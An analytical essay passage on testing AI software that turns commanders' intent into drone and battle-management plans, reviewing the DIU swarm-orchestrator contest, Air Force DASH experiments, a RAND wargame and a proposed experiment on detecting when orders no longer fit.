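Language models now handle misspellings and abbreviations far better than the 2016 program did, so its difficulty with ordinary messages is probably no longer typical. The Pentagon wants to use this ability to let one person command many vehicles at once. On 13 January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, joined the Navy and a group that develops autonomous weapons in opening a contest. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million for an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines. Companies that fail one stage cannot enter the next.

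The entrants' software must handle more than formation commands. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* explains that it must coordinate different kinds of vehicle, adapt the plan to new information without stopping to ask for instructions, and work when the link is intermittent. The rules also require it to show operators accurately whether they can reach their vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control".

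That last requirement addresses a real danger. The launch pilot of the Reaper that crashed in May 2017 wrongly believed that the aircraft had its new emergency route. A commander who gives one spoken order to 20 drones could make the same mistake about all of them.

The six-month competition described in DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026) had still not reported results ten months after its launch. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon said on 19 November that it would publish them when the contest ended. If SpaceX won, a force that also used the company's Starlink satellites could depend on it both to transmit orders and to interpret them.

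Developers' demonstrations are weaker evidence than a contest with a pass mark. The day after the launch, the Pentagon released a video of an experiment called Swarm Forge, in which a leader drone and three attack drones hit three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The video lasts less than 90 seconds and shows one success. It does not include the number of attempts or a comparison with human pilots.

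It is also unclear which decisions the drones made. The video's narrator said the leader drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, the company that supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. If so, the software planned only how to divide up and time an attack that a person had already chosen. Another company, Primordial, says it has tested voice-operated drones in the field for Army special forces. This is also a developer's claim, with no published error rate.

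### Battle plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software teams built planning tools and battle managers tried them in simulated fights. The Air Force measured the results itself and has published figures from them.

In the first experiment, people with the tools produced three times as many valid solutions to problems such as striking a target or refuelling an aircraft. Officials told Breaking Defense that the machines' errors were "on par with human error". In the second experiment, human staff and software planned strikes on a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds.

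Some of the ten plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude on the software's subtle mistakes, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software as being as accurate as people. Both descriptions can be true, because many human plans fail too. In one case, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force calculated that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent.

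Checking for bad plans takes up some of the time saved. If an officer needs two minutes per plan, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the human staff needed to write three. The officer could stop at the first sound plan, which would take about three minutes on average if 70 per cent are valid. But the officer would have to notice an error as subtle as a wrong sensor within two minutes. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, far more than any staff could read.

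The third experiment had the best results. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account by Henley, reports that seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The tools produced plans in under a minute, and up to 97 per cent of the plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically needed about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. The organisers watched for hallucinations, which are answers the software made up, and observed none.

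The 97 per cent figure is for the best tools, while the 48 per cent figure is for human performance in general. Selecting the best tools after seeing the results makes them look better than they are. If all seven tools were really right 80 per cent of the time and each wrote 30 plans, the luckiest would score about 90 per cent on average. A 10-point boost from luck could not explain a 49-point gap, so the best tools probably did plan better than the people in this simulation. Henley does not report an average for all seven tools, how many plans each produced, or who judged the plans.

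The simulation also could not fully represent weather, which had caused trouble before, so the organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand. The result does not show whether the tools had learned to choose sensors for bad weather. Judges rated plans that nobody carried out, so an error that appears only in flight would not have affected their ratings.

One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and found them a good starting point. Such plans are very useful to a person who will complete them, but a drone cut off from its operators would have to fly them as they stood.

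The Air Force continued this work in 2026. In June, Edwards (2026) reported on a related trial (*Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*), and in September she reported on another trial from the original series (*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

### A wargame with imaginary machines

A plan can be sound in itself and still damage the commander's aim if other people misread it. RAND, an American research institute, explored this danger in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The game imagined a future crisis in East Asia in which China, the United States and America's allies all had large autonomous forces. Players chose how much freedom to give their systems. An account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, gives the main moves:

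1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI adviser.
2. Japan and the United States hold exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic. China only watches.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans cannot see the point, and the blockade fails.
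4. China turns to unrestricted submarine warfare. It sinks an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shoots down unmanned aircraft that are hunting its submarines.
5. Japan and the United States sink a Chinese submarine with a crew on board, which causes the first deaths. China fires missiles at their fleets, the fleets withdraw, and China declares victory.

RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines are the ones in danger, as was mostly true of the American and Japanese side. People can reconsider, and losing a machine gives less reason for revenge than losing a person. The risk of escalation is greatest when machines make the decisions and people are in danger, as was mostly true of China. But the safer arrangement left the Americans and Japanese reacting to China's moves.

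The reasoning is plausible, but the game is weak evidence for it. China differed from its opponents in its strategy, its players and where it put its machines, and any of these could explain what happened. In addition, the side that relied on human judgement chose to launch the first deadly attack. RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but confusion seems to have mattered more in the moves above. Nobody understood the one-ship blockade, and both sides may have thought that destroying unmanned vehicles was a small step.

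The machines were imaginary too, because neither country had deployed such forces at scale. One game can show planners a chain of events they had not thought of, such as a machine sending a signal that no human opponent can interpret, but not how likely that chain is or how a real system would behave.

Researchers have tried to make wargames more like experiments. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles in company-sized battles. For *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers at CSIS, an American think tank, ran crisis games in early 2023 as a randomised trial, varying what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts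 in a new wargame. An article in War on the Rocks argues for games that control the variables and are run often enough to support statistical analysis.

These studies can separate causes that RAND's single game could not. But they mostly concern decisions in a crisis, and answering like an expert in such a game does not show that a language model can direct a drone.

### When the order no longer fits

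Existing tests cover the three abilities very unevenly:

| Test | Parsing an order | Planning within limits | Departing from the task | Distant commander and broken link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software pilot, 2016 | Tested with model messages | Tested in a simple simulation | Not tested, though teams had to handle new targets | Neither |
| Air Force planning trials, 2025 | Not measured separately | Tested, with up to 97% valid plans | No reported result | No reported test |
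| Swarm contest, 2026 | Results not yet published | Results not yet published | Not a stated requirement | Unreliable links required, results not yet published |
| Swarm Forge video, 2026 | Demonstration only | Demonstration only | Not shown | Not shown |
| RAND wargame, 2020 | Imaginary machines | Imaginary machines | Imaginary machines | A ship loses its AI adviser |

The evidence is strongest for planning within limits. None of the published results shows a machine detecting that its order no longer serves its purpose and choosing something better. A new target, as in Cooke's simulation, does not test this ability because it is an extra task from the same people with the same aim. The swarm contest could come closer because it requires software to adapt its plan, but a program could adapt its route perfectly without checking whether watching Line Bravo still served a purpose.

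None of the published results come from a real machine whose commander was far away and out of contact. The researchers in the 2016 experiment planned to run the program at an Air Force laboratory in Ohio while its teammates sat in Arizona, but they moved the program to Arizona because firewalls made the connection so difficult. RAND's game included a broken link, but this had little effect because the Chinese carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on its AI adviser.

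Experimenters could adapt Shattuck's surprise reports for the missing test. After a commander had written an order for an unmanned vehicle, they would cut off contact with the commander and present the surprises to the software, a crew in another country and a crew beside the runway. All three would have the same order and sensor data, and none could ask questions. Comparing the two crews would show whether distance still mattered when nobody could reach the commander, and comparing both with the software would show where the software did better or worse. The commander would judge all the responses without knowing who or what had produced them.

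If the crews matched Shattuck's officers, at 53 per cent, and the software reached 80 per cent, around 50 independent surprises for each group would give the experimenters about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also need an equal number of false alarms, such as a convoy that turns towards the ford and then comes back to the bridge, because otherwise a program that abandoned its orders at every surprise would get a perfect score.
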